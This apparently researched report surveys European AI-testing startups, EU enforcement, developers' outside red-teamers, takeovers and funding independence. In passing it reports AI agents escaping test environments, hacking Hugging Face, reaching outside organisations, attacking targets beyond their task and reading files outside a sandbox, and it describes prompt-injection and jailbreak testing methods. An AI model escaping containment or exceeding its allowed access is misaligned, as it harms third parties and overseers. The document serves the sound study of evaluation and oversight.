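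In October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the AI Office's information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, presumably because it regulates models on the Union market and the agents were still being tested.

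These requests are for information and involve no testing, and the Commission isn't publicly known to have carried out a formal evaluation under Article 92. Testing tools have therefore had little opportunity to play a part in enforcement so far. The question about external evaluators could still indirectly bring the startups business from developers, because a developer that has kept outside testers away now has to explain this to its supervisor.

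### Official tests of models

The European Commission's science service (the Joint Research Centre, or JRC) and the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) confirmed in October 2026 that they were testing Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Stanciuc (2026) relays the details from Politico in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*.

The JRC's study also covers leading American and European models and looks at their abilities, limits and risks. The JRC runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers and has not asked their developers for special access. The developers therefore can't see the questions, change a model during testing or cut off the JRC, as they could if it used their online services. According to a Commission official, safety and security are not the main focus, so the study should not be treated as an investigation under the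 Act.

ENISA's interest is closer to the startups'. *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reported that the agency was already testing two of the strongest American models, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, for cyber risks in September. It depends on the developers for access to such closed models. By the end of 2026, ENISA and the JRC also plan to open a platform where sectors such as energy, finance and health can try AI tools on mock networks. If the platform is free or cheap, it could compete with commercial tests, though it might also need some of them.

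Neither body is known to use software from LatticeFlow AI, Giskard or PRISM Eval, and the reports don't identify any other supplier. The Commission has been building its own knowledge of testing. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises an article in *Science*, co-written by staff of the AI Office and the JRC, about how much testing is enough to learn something useful about a risk without overburdening developers. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. It can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, whose tasks include advising on evaluation methods, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PIs Sahar & Maksym join EU AI Act* (2026).

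In-house expertise doesn't necessarily reduce an authority's demand for outside tools. It helps the authority choose a good product, but it also helps it assemble free software and write its own tests, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Inspect, the framework COMPL-AI now runs on.

### National authorities and notified bodies

National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, will oversee most high-risk systems. They could be good customers in the long run, since they'll have to examine hiring software, credit-scoring models and many other systems without the AI Office's specialists. None is publicly known to use a tool from the three firms.

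By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025. The figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The high-risk duties have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest, so an authority that bought a testing platform today would have few high-risk systems to check with it.

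In 2024 the European Commission called for proposals to pilot "Union testing facilities", which would help national authorities check whether AI systems on the market meet the AI Act. The pilot was to deliver a validated set of testing procedures and tools, along with training material. A national authority with access to such a facility has less reason to buy its own software, but startups could sell to the facility or supply it through a consortium.

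Notified bodies, which independently assess some high-risk systems, have the same reason to wait, and none is publicly known to use the firms' tools. LNE's membership of the Capgemini consortium suggests that established laboratories will be strong competitors to the startups. The consortium's stated expertise includes AI evaluation and conformity assessment, and LNE has long tested and certified products. Such a laboratory could license a startup's scanner, but it can also develop its own methods.

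Supervisors outside the EU haven't clearly adopted the tools either. LatticeFlow AI and another Swiss company, Unique AI, have published a blueprint for banks that turns the principles of FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, into technical tests. They call it "FINMA-aligned", which means they designed it to fit those principles, not that FINMA has approved it or uses it to inspect banks.

### Why other organisations won the work

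The Commission hasn't publicly explained why it preferred the winning bids, and none of the three startups is known to have bid. The documented reasons come from the winners and the tender notice, and they show what the successful bidders could offer, but not how the Commission scored them or how close other bidders came.

SecureBio already had a virology test it could supply, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had earlier contracted it for similar evaluations. Technopolis had helped the AI Office prepare the first Code of Practice, so it knew both the client and the rules. Capgemini says its consortium combines cyber risk management, operational security, AI evaluation and conformity assessment. Few startups could have supplied all four to a public buyer that wanted a single contractor.

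Each risk lot in the notice combined workshops, private tests, procedures, monitoring and complex studies on request, which favoured broad teams. A company whose main product is an automated scanner or red-teaming tool could have done part of this work, but would have needed partners for the rest.

The subject matter probably counted against the startups as well. Their public tests measure little of a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, the subjects of the first two lots. The firms would have had a better case for sociotechnical risks, since COMPL-AI and Phare both test for bias, and for the software in lot 6.

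Red teaming is harder to explain this way, because it is PRISM Eval's speciality and FAR.AI's tasks include it in both the first and fourth lots. One plausible reason is a preference for a research nonprofit with a longer record, since FAR.AI was founded in 2022 and PRISM Eval was barely a year old when bids closed. It is equally possible that PRISM Eval didn't bid or joined a consortium that lost.

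Size doesn't explain all the results. Capgemini has more than 410,000 employees, but FAR.AI, SaferAI and Algorithm Audit are all small. SaferAI is also based in Paris, like Giskard and PRISM Eval, so being small and French didn't rule an organisation out. The three small organisations either led or joined teams whose members had different skills.

Independence might also have mattered. A startup that sells tests to model developers would have a conflict of interest if it helped the regulator investigate them, so nonprofits may look safer. But Capgemini makes money by helping companies adopt AI, so commercial ties to the industry can't have ruled a bidder out. The AI Office could also manage conflicts case by case, for example by keeping a contractor out of evaluations of its own clients.

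The private tools create a difficulty for software companies. A startup normally pays to develop a test once and sells it many times, but the Commission wants tests that nobody else has, so the contractor can't sell the same ones to developers. That suits a research group or a consultancy, which charges for its time, better than a company whose investors expect it to grow by selling the same product to more customers.

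A startup may therefore find it easier to enter public work as a subcontractor, supplying red teaming or software to a team that already has the biologists, lawyers and project managers. According to the European Commission, the AI Office has also invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications that external evaluators should have. Recognition under any resulting rules would help the firms sell to model developers, whose testing budgets are far larger than €9 million spread over six lots.

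## Use by model developers and by companies that deploy AI

Large model developers mostly use their own staff and a small circle of American and British testers to try to break new models before release. They should be natural customers for the startups, since they release new models every few months and want evidence of such testing. Most of LatticeFlow AI's and Giskard's customers are instead companies that deploy AI, and those companies increasingly want to supervise running agents as well as test models.

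### Outside testers in the developers' reports

Developers describe a new model's tests in a system card, also called a model card, and often mention outside testers there.

| Developer | Model | Outside testers named | Others mentioned without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Four red-teaming organisations |
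| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5; Mythos 5.1 | Gray Swan, METR | At least one partner |
| Google | Gemini 3 | None | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Apollo Research | None known |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | None | Yes |

The fullest account is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gray Swan tried 1,810 prompt injections on the model while it wrote code, used tools or operated a computer. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one injection would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of biology and its safeguards. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. Irregular, a security company, set the model 226 hacking challenges based on real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

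The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a London organisation, looked for misbehaviour that nobody had requested. In the institute's simulated hacking exercises, the model attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Apollo had three days, compared with 20 business days in the Code of Practice's example. It cautioned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the time was short and partly because the model often remarked that it was being tested.

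None of these five organisations is from continental Europe, and most of their work concerned dangerous abilities or loss of control, which the startups' public tests barely cover. Jailbreak testing is closer to the startups' work, and OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organisations for it. PRISM Eval would fit best in this group, but the card doesn't name the four, so it doesn't show whether PRISM Eval took part.

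Anthropic used a Gray Swan benchmark to test Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model, for prompt injection. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names METR, an American nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, and mentions a partner who saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Fable 5 also went through more than 1,000 hours of external red teaming and a bug bounty, but the testers are anonymous.

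Google is less open about external testing. According to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, the model card Google published for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025 didn't mention external testing, and twelve days later Google added a mention of "third party external testers" without details. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that he couldn't understand why Google didn't name the institutions that tested Gemini 3. He pointed out that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* commits the company to involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves Google to decide when that is.

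When Meta announced Muse Spark in April 2026, it named Apollo Research as an outside evaluator and reported Apollo's finding that the model very often recognised that it was being tested. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) states that xAI gave third parties an early version of the model to test, but doesn't name them.

In 2025 Amazon published results for its Nova Premier model from BET, a red-teaming tool made by the continental European startup PRISM Eval. The French developer Mistral would be an obvious client for two testing firms in its own city, but it isn't publicly known to have named either as an evaluator.

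### What the lists leave out

A startup's absence from a system card is only weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all mention testers they don't identify, and red-teaming contracts often forbid testers to speak about their work. LatticeFlow AI (2026) says that frontier AI labs trust it, but not which ones or what they bought. This could be true even if no system card names the company.

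Developers also publish more than one report, so a firm missing from OpenAI's card for Astra could have worked on another of its models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists eight further cards and updates, including one for GPT-6 Cyber.

LatticeFlow AI may also have a link to a European developer. In September 2025, Imanol Schlag, the technical lead of the Swiss language model Apertus, spoke at an event that LatticeFlow AI hosted with ETH Zurich, and TechIntelPro's *LatticeFlow AI Launches AI GO for Evidence-Based Governance* quotes him. His appearance does not show that the Apertus team hired the company.

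Outside researchers have started to review developers' system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announces a review by a centre at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting was. They didn't test the models. Outside reviewers like these can't identify testers whom a developer leaves unnamed, though they can criticise the developer for hiding the names.

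### Developers' own attackers

BET's main selling point is that it automatically adapts its attacks to the model. OpenAI has built the same kind of tool for itself, GPT-Red, and uses the attacks it generates both to test models and to train them to resist. OpenAI also runs attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns, and it reports how often the model resists as the number of attempts grows. PRISM Eval's count of attempts to the first jailbreak measures much the same thing.

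The scale of OpenAI's automated red teaming of Astra is hard for a startup to match. One measured part of it used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or $400,000 at an assumed $2 per hour, excluding the models that carried out the attacks. OpenAI's testers could also read Astra's reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, so they could see why an attack had failed, while an outsider who sees only a refusal has to guess the reason.

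On a fixed set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the training, because attacking models had written the prompts to break earlier GPT models, which almost guaranteed a low score for the older model.

OpenAI's criteria for judging the four anonymous organisations' work suggest what a developer wants from a red-teaming supplier. A jailbreak must unlock much of what OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model competent. For hacking, testers check competence by running the jailbroken model on a benchmark of software exploits. A special interface showed the organisations which layer of protection had blocked an attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met the criteria. A startup that reports only that a model produced forbidden text would not meet this standard, because the text might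 be useless.

Developers also tend to keep these suppliers. OpenAI describes longstanding relationships in which testers learn its policies and refine their attacks over several launches. Much of what the Code of Practice covers seems to have had a precedent, and probably a supplier, before European firms could use the law as a sales argument. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. Such passages don't prove that a company does what it describes, and the paper does not assess legal compliance.

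A newcomer can still offer developers attacks that their models haven't been trained on. OpenAI had half of its fixed jailbreak prompts written by an attacker that it had kept out of the training data, to check whether the model had learned to resist attacks in general or only the ones it had seen. An outside company's tool can serve the same purpose if the developer hasn't trained on it. The tool becomes less useful each time the developer trains on its attacks, so the supplier has to keep inventing new ones.

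### A Zurich benchmark in an American model card

Developers can use a test without a contract with its makers. xAI uses AgentDojo to measure how well Grok 4.20 resists prompt injection. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, a Zurich startup, published AgentDojo in 2024.

AgentDojo gives a model tools and an ordinary task, such as paying a bill from a bank account. A document the model has to read contains an attacker's instruction, for example to send money to a different account. The benchmark then checks the simulated account to determine whether the model finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Both results are necessary because an agent that does nothing would resist every prompt injection but never complete the user's task.

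This is the deepest documented use of a continental European robustness test in a leading developer's safety work, but it brought in no revenue by itself because anyone can run AgentDojo for free. COMPL-AI and Phare are also free, but the developers in the table aren't known to report scores on either. One likely reason for the difference is that AgentDojo arrived just as agents were becoming commercially important and measured something for which developers had few good tests. COMPL-AI mostly repackaged benchmarks that developers already had.

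### Giskard and Google DeepMind

Giskard's best-known work with a developer is its collaboration with Google DeepMind. In *Toward Secure & Trustworthy AI*, a talk at the InCyber conference, Google researcher Bursztein (2025) presented two joint releases: Phare, Giskard's benchmark, and LMEval, a free program for running benchmarks on models from different companies.

LMEval reduces the work of running a benchmark across AI providers, each of which has its own interface. It sends the same questions to every provider in the format that provider expects, and when a model or question is added, it runs only the missing tests. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and already covers 20 models, adding a model takes 1,000 new answers instead of 21,000 for a complete rerun. Adding 50 questions takes another 50 answers for each model. This avoids considerable repeated testing for a benchmark like Phare,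 which has grown from 17 models to 71.

Bursztein calls Phare independent. That seems fair as far as who designed the questions, since Giskard's researchers wrote the paper. But Google DeepMind helped pay for the benchmark, and its models are among those tested. Google's older models did badly on jailbreaks, so the results at least show no obvious favour to the company.

The collaboration would matter more if it had changed a model, but it is unclear whether it has. Giskard gives developers their results before publication, so they can act on them. Gemini 3.0 Pro was the first Google model in Phare's results to resist more than half of the jailbreaks. Giskard's findings may have contributed, but a new model also differs from its predecessor in its data, training and size, and Google has not publicly credited Giskard with the improvement. Better evidence of Giskard's influence would be a release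 note that names the finding, or a model that improved sharply on the kind of attack Giskard had reported and hardly at all on others.

No developer is publicly known to have fixed a model in response to a report from Giskard, LatticeFlow AI or PRISM Eval, though some may well have done so without disclosing it. By contrast, OpenAI reports that it added protections after its own automated searches found new jailbreaks that elicited help with software exploits.

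### Companies that deploy AI

Giskard lists AXA, BNP Paribas and Michelin as customers. The list is plausible, since all three are large companies with chatbots and internal assistants to test, but it comes from Giskard itself and doesn't show how widely each company uses the Hub. A company on the list might use it for every application it launches, or a single team there might have tried it for three months.

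LatticeFlow AI gives more detail about some of its customers.

| Customer or partner | What is public | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unique AI | Blueprint for securing agents in banks; use of the platform | Both companies |
| Axpo | Assessment of AI risk and performance at an energy company | LatticeFlow AI |
| PastaHR | Evidence on accuracy, robustness and security under the AI Act | LatticeFlow AI |
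| SAP | Listing in SAP's online store; described as a user | LatticeFlow AI; the listing is public |
| An industrial company and a healthcare company | Use of the platform | LatticeFlow AI, without names |

The best-supported case is Unique AI, which makes AI software for finance. Its chief data officer, Sina Wulfmeyer, stated in LatticeFlow AI's July 2026 announcement that LatticeFlow AI's platform provides continuous evidence that Unique AI's systems are reliable and safe. This is stronger evidence than a customer logo on a supplier's website, because a named executive at a customer has more to lose from a false statement than the supplier does. The announcement also quotes Apostol Vassilev, an expert at the US standards agency NIST, who argues that organisations should monitor AI while it runs instead of relying on periodic paper reviews. He doesn't mention the product, so his comment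 doesn't endorse it.

PastaHR is the customer most relevant to the AI Act. *Control AI Risk in the Agentic World* describes LatticeFlow AI's work for PastaHR on accuracy, robustness and security, which Article 15 covers. If PastaHR's software helps to choose job applicants, it is a high-risk system and its provider will have to assess it by December 2027. A small provider without a testing team has a good reason to pay another company to produce the evidence for that assessment. LatticeFlow AI gives no scores on its page and doesn't claim that the product passed a conformity assessment.

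SAP is harder to classify. TechIntelPro's *LatticeFlow AI Partners with SAP to Enable Enterprise AI Risk Control* (2026) reports that LatticeFlow AI's platform went on sale in the SAP Store in March. By July the startup was listing SAP among the enterprises its platform helps, which could mean that SAP tests its own agents with the software or only that SAP's customers can buy it.

An October 2025 release on Business Wire announced LatticeFlow AI's partnership with Vanta, an American company that sells compliance software. A software supplier has LatticeFlow AI test its product, and the results go on the supplier's page in Vanta's Trust Center, where potential customers can read them. This could spare suppliers and customers a long questionnaire. The tests are also useful regardless of the AI Act's timetable, because a bank can ask its suppliers for evidence at any time.

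The evidence for KPMG is weaker. LatticeFlow AI lists the firm among the organisations that trust it. Matthias Bossardt, a partner at KPMG Switzerland, and Adrian Ott, the chief AI officer at EY Switzerland, appear in the company's account of its September 2025 event, but Bossardt's comment is about the need for good AI governance in general. Consultancies could become an important sales channel because they advise the banks and insurers that the startups want to reach, but the number of KPMG clients that have bought a test through the firm is not public.

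In June 2026, LatticeFlow AI announced that Gartner, a market research company, had "recognized" it in a new report on AI governance platforms. LatticeFlow AI's *Download the Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* uses the phrase "mentioned in" instead. Gartner's reports of this type sort vendors into four groups on a chart, and vendors normally advertise their group. The word "mentioned" may mean that LatticeFlow AI is not on the chart.

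### Free software and its invisible users

Giskard's library is free to download and has several thousand stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code. Starring a project takes one click, so the count indicates interest in the library but not how many people use it.

Download counts don't measure use reliably either. A team that makes 40 code changes a day, and whose build server reinstalls the library for each one, produces about 800 downloads in a month with 20 working days. A bank that downloads the library once and copies it to an internal server counts as one download, however many of its teams run it. The number of contributors is a stricter measure because contributors have at least read the code, but it includes Giskard's own employees.

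Research that uses Giskard's scanner is the most reliable evidence of its use outside the company. Brokman and colleagues chose it as one of the four scanners they compared, so specialists without a stake in the company considered it one of the main options. But they used version 2, and Giskard's rewrite requires existing users to move to quite different software. The old version's popularity doesn't show how many have switched.

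### From testing models to supervising agents

LatticeFlow AI started by making individual models more robust. Its customers now have many more AI systems to worry about, including some that can send emails, change records or spend money. In 2026 the company rebuilt its business to help customers deal with these systems.

In January, LatticeFlow AI bought AI Sonar, a Dublin company that finds the AI systems in an organisation's computers and cloud services (LatticeFlow AI, 2026). These include "shadow AI", tools that employees or suppliers have introduced without telling the people responsible for risk. The purchase filled a gap, because companies can only test the AI systems they know about. LatticeFlow AI also gained a third development office, after Zurich and Sofia, and a new head of engineering, Paul Mansfield, from AI Sonar's former parent company.

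The single platform followed in July. It combines AI Sonar's inventory with LatticeFlow AI's tests and a public catalogue of more than 40 sets of rules and standards, including the AI Act. The catalogue links each rule to controls, and the controls to tests that a customer can run. For agents, the tests include attempts to make them leak data, take unauthorised actions, abuse their access rights or run up large bills. LatticeFlow also monitors systems in use to catch new risks as they appear.

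A bank might, for example, give an agent access to its payment system. The inventory records the agent and what it can reach. Before launch, a tester hides an instruction in an invoice to see whether the agent will pay the wrong account. After launch, the platform repeats the tests when the model or the agent's tools change. The bank's risk officer sees a score that depends on how the agent is used, so the same weakness counts for more in a payment agent than in one that summarises meetings.

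Many companies lack the staff to manage AI risks themselves. In September, LatticeFlow AI (2026) introduced the AI Risk Center, a managed service in which its own experts assess a customer's systems and help control the risks. This moves the company closer to consultancy, which usually grows more slowly than software because each new customer requires more staff.

The change makes good commercial sense. A customer may buy a model test once, but it needs an inventory and monitoring for as long as it uses AI. Paid model tests also compete with free benchmarks, while few free tools cover a whole company. The delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties also made it risky to depend on the Act. LatticeFlow AI still tests models and published results on political bias in Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, but these studies now look more like publicity for the platform than the main product.

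Giskard has gone beyond testing with its guardrail, Guards. A guardrail is harder to get right than a test because its false alarms interrupt customers, while a test's false alarms only give an engineer a few extra results to read. Suppose a bank's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 would break the bank's rules. A guardrail that stops 90% of bad actions and wrongly stops 1% of good ones will block 9 bad actions and about 100 good ones, so only about one block in twelve is justified. For half of the blocks to be justified, it could wrongly stop no more than about 0.09% of good actions.

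Attacks that succeed in a test show where a guardrail is needed, and the actions a guardrail blocks can become new test cases. It therefore makes sense to buy testing and guardrails from one supplier. The drawback is that the supplier then tests its own guardrails.

### Takeovers

Several neighbouring firms reached the same market by selling themselves to larger companies.

| Firm | Origin | Buyer | Announced | Main product |
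|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs | Zurich | Snyk | June 2025 | Guardrails and security checks for agents |
| Lakera | Zurich | Check Point | September 2025 | Guardrails, with some red teaming |
| SplxAI | Zagreb | Zscaler | November 2025 | Automated red teaming |
| trail ML | Munich | Collibra | October 2026 | AI governance |

Snyk, Check Point and Zscaler are security companies headquartered outside the European Union. Collibra, which sells data management software, started in Brussels and moved to New York in 2015 (Stan, 2026, *Collibra acquires Munich’s trail ML to automate AI governance*). It bought trail ML, a three-year-old Munich company, for an undisclosed price. trail ML's agents work out which rules apply to an AI system, check whether its controls work, and repeat the assessment when the evidence changes. Another part of the product blocks an agent's action if it would break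 a policy.

The three main firms are not on this list so far. LatticeFlow AI has been a buyer. Giskard was still releasing new products under its own name in November 2026, and no sale is publicly known. PRISM Eval isn't known to have been sold either, but there is much less public information about it. It won a French defence prize in 2025, which is poor evidence of how a young company is doing more than a year later.

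### Did the takeovers spread the tools or end outside testing?

The main argument for wider use is distribution. Collibra has more than 700 customers, including 78 of the 500 largest American companies by revenue, and can offer trail ML's software to all of them. A startup would need years to get approval from that many purchasing departments. Security companies have a similar advantage because they already control the points through which a customer's data passes. If an existing firewall can inspect prompts, the customer doesn't have to approve a new supplier.

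So far, this is only an opportunity for growth. Collibra published no customer numbers for trail ML, and nobody can calculate growth since the sale without a figure from before it. Buyers sometimes want a startup's engineers more than its product, and then stop selling the product separately and make it part of a larger package.

The opposite reading is that the market lost outsiders who could criticise everyone. This is partly true of SplxAI, whose main business was attacking AI systems and which now belongs to a company that sells protection for them. A tester with such an owner has reason to report that unprotected systems are dangerous and that its owner's product makes them safe. But testing was a smaller part of the other three firms' business. Lakera and Invariant Labs mainly sold guardrails before they were acquired, so they already had this incentive.

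A takeover also doesn't necessarily stop a firm from testing other companies' models. In October 2025, weeks after Check Point announced that it was buying Lakera, researchers from Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute published a benchmark of how well language models resist attacks when they drive agents. Check Point doesn't make the leading language models, so it has little reason to favour one developer over another. Independence under the Code of Practice means independence from the developer whose model is being tested, so an evaluator owned by a security company could still qualify, while one owned by a model developer could not, at least for its owner's models.

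On this evidence, the takeovers ended less outside testing than one would expect from the list of acquired firms, and their effect on the spread of the tools is still unknown. The change in what the companies sell probably matters more than the takeovers. The acquired firms now earn money from controlling AI systems as well as from finding their faults, and so do LatticeFlow AI and Giskard, which are still independent.

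## Who funds the firms and how independent they are

LatticeFlow AI, Giskard and PRISM Eval evaluate other companies' products, so readers of their results need to know who pays them. Their investors and grants are the easiest sources of money to trace. The amount each customer pays probably matters more, but it is usually private.

### Where the money came from

The table shows the main funding sums for LatticeFlow AI and Giskard. For comparison, it includes White Circle, a younger Paris company that sells guardrails and also publishes tests of models.

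| Firm | Source | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatticeFlow AI | American and European investors | Over $17 million in total | By October 2024 |
| LatticeFlow AI | Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency | About $3 million | October 2024 |
| Giskard | Two venture funds and ten individuals | €1.5 million | December 2022 |
| White Circle | A group including staff of large AI developers | $11 million | May 2026 |

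Both LatticeFlow AI figures come from the company itself (LatticeFlow AI, 2024). The investors' total presumably includes an early round of $2.8 million reported by Startupticker, so most of that money arrived later. Innosuisse chose 33 projects from 373 applications, including LatticeFlow AI's proposal for a platform that would connect companies' AI policies to technical tests. The grant made up about 15% of the roughly $20 million the company had received from investors and Innosuisse.

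KPMG Switzerland joined the project as a partner, and its Matthias Bossardt said the platform would improve KPMG's advisory services. KPMG therefore gains if more companies decide they need such tests, regardless of which models do well in them. LatticeFlow AI also named the US Army and "Singaporean Defense" as customers, so it has received government money from sales as well as from a grant.

The European fund Elaia led the round that Giskard (2022) announced, and the American fund Bessemer Venture Partners and ten individuals also invested. One of the individuals, Julien Chaumond, was chief technology officer of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Most of the others ran or had helped to build software and internet companies. Tech.eu's funding tracker entry, *Giskard*, lists no later round.

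The €1.5 million Giskard raised in 2022 would pay ten people for two years at a full cost of €75,000 each, but the company was still releasing products almost four years later. It presumably now gets most of its money from sales, grants and sponsorship, so its customers and sponsors matter more to its independence than its 2022 investors do.

Some of the firms' funding comes from public bodies. CORDIS lists Giskard's project under the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, in a scheme that combines a grant with an investment. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, has also supported the company. Google DeepMind helped pay for the Phare benchmark.

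PRISM Eval's best-known outside links are its prize from the French defence ministry and the results Amazon published for one of its own models. Neither shows who owns the company. A developer that wants to appoint it as an independent evaluator can ask for a list of its shareholders and largest sources of income.

White Circle's backers include senior staff at companies whose models a tester would want to examine. *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (Nolan, 2026) names Romain Huet of OpenAI, Guillaume Lample of Mistral, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Durk Kingma, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Anthropic. A photo caption also lists DeepMind among the backers' employers, but the article names nobody from there.

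### Fees from the company under test

Whether a client's fee pushes a test result up or down depends on how the client plans to use the result. A bank that scans its own chatbot before launch is worse off if faults are hidden, because its customers will find them later. A software supplier wants a high score if it shows its results to potential customers, as LatticeFlow AI's partnership with Vanta allows. A developer that needs an outside report before it can release a model also wants a high score.

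A tester can please such a client without falsifying anything. Suppose a product resists 80% of attacks. The tester runs 100 attacks on it five times, with small changes in settings that make no real difference, and the client publishes only the best run. The standard error of each run is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or four percentage points. The best of five independent runs is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value, so the published score will average about 85%.

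*Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report AI evaluations, warns that even rigorous evaluations can mislead if someone reports them selectively, and that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to influence the reporting. The obvious remedy is for the tester to fix the settings in advance and state how many runs it did.

Small firms are more exposed to this kind of pressure than large ones. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the AI companies they evaluate. A startup with 12 employees might have to dismiss a third of them if it lost one large developer as a client. Both sides can foresee this, so the developer can exert pressure without making a threat.

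Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). At the time, there were no agreed standards for such evaluators.

That week the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed. It doesn't rule out fees, but it does rule out payment that depends on the findings, ownership by a leading AI developer, and other significant business with the developer. The last condition would be awkward for a software company, since a developer that used Giskard's Hub all year could hardly appoint Giskard as its embedded evaluator as well.

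LatticeFlow AI, Giskard and PRISM Eval are not publicly known to have changed a result for a paying client, so this bias remains a possibility. The nearest documented problem is LatticeFlow AI's "proven secure" headline, which overstated the result of its tests of open models with SambaNova. There is no evidence that money was the reason, and startups also exaggerate in press releases when no sponsor is involved.

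Because COMPL-AI's code is open, anyone who doubts a score can run the suite on the same model with the same settings. In private red teaming, however, often only the client and the tester see the attacks, so readers have to take the summary on trust.

### A sponsor whose models are in the ranking

Google DeepMind's support for Phare is harder to judge than an ordinary fee, because the sponsor of a ranking gains if its own models score well and also if its competitors' models score badly. The sponsor could influence the ranking before anyone runs a test, for example if the designers preferred topics on which its models were known to be strong.

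The benchmark may be biased in Google's favour, but a large bias is unlikely because Google's models scored poorly on jailbreak resistance. A sponsor that controlled the benchmark would probably not have let Giskard add the jailbreak module.

Outsiders can check part of this themselves. A researcher could run Phare's 1,000 public jailbreak prompts on several developers' models and compare the scores with those from the 3,600 private ones, if Giskard released the latter separately. For a model that resists about half of the attacks, the standard error of the difference is

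√(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/3,600) ≈ 0.018

or just under two points. If Google's models did five or six points better on the private prompts than on the public ones, and other developers' models did not, somebody should ask why. The comparison wouldn't detect a bias that affected both sets of prompts equally, such as a skewed choice of attack types.

Giskard also shows developers their results before publication. This is a sensible way to catch errors, and Giskard offers it to developers in general, not just the sponsor. But developers are more likely to report mistakes that lower their scores than mistakes that raise them. If they all do this, scores will end up slightly too high, especially for companies with enough staff to check the results.

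Having several funders partly protects Giskard's independence from Google. The EU and Bpifrance have no obvious reason to favour Google, and Giskard would survive the loss of one sponsor more easily than a project with only one. The protection depends on Google DeepMind's share of the costs, since a sponsor that pays 70% can end the project, unlike one that pays 10%.

### Investors who work for developers

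White Circle is the clearest example of a firm that tests models made by its backers' employers. Two of the backers Nolan names work for OpenAI and Anthropic, and White Circle tested both companies' models for KillBench, which it published in May 2026. KillBench made 15 models, including some from Google and xAI, choose which of two fictional people should die, and varied details such as their nationality, religion or brand of phone. White Circle ran more than a million experiments and reported that these details changed the models' choices.

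An investor can influence a company through votes, a board seat or the promise of more money. Individuals in a round of this kind usually hold stakes too small to outvote the founders, which limits their power over the tester. But their interest in the test results comes mostly from shares in their employer, which may be worth far more than their stake in the startup. Softer forms of influence include introductions to customers and the hope that the employer will one day buy the startup.

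KillBench shows no sign that White Circle's investors softened it. If anything, its results embarrass the investors' employers. The results also suit White Circle, whose founder, Denis Shilov, asked in the same article why anyone would trust Anthropic to judge its own models' outputs. That question is fair, and a customer could ask White Circle a milder version of it, since an Anthropic employee is among its shareholders.

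Giskard's list of investors raises less concern. Hugging Face distributes other companies' models and has no evident reason to prefer one large developer to another. But the list gives only one job per person, as of December 2022, and people in this field often advise or invest in several companies. Venture funds also hold shares in many firms, so a fund that owns part of a tester may also own part of a developer. The names alone aren't enough to rule out such links for Giskard or LatticeFlow AI.

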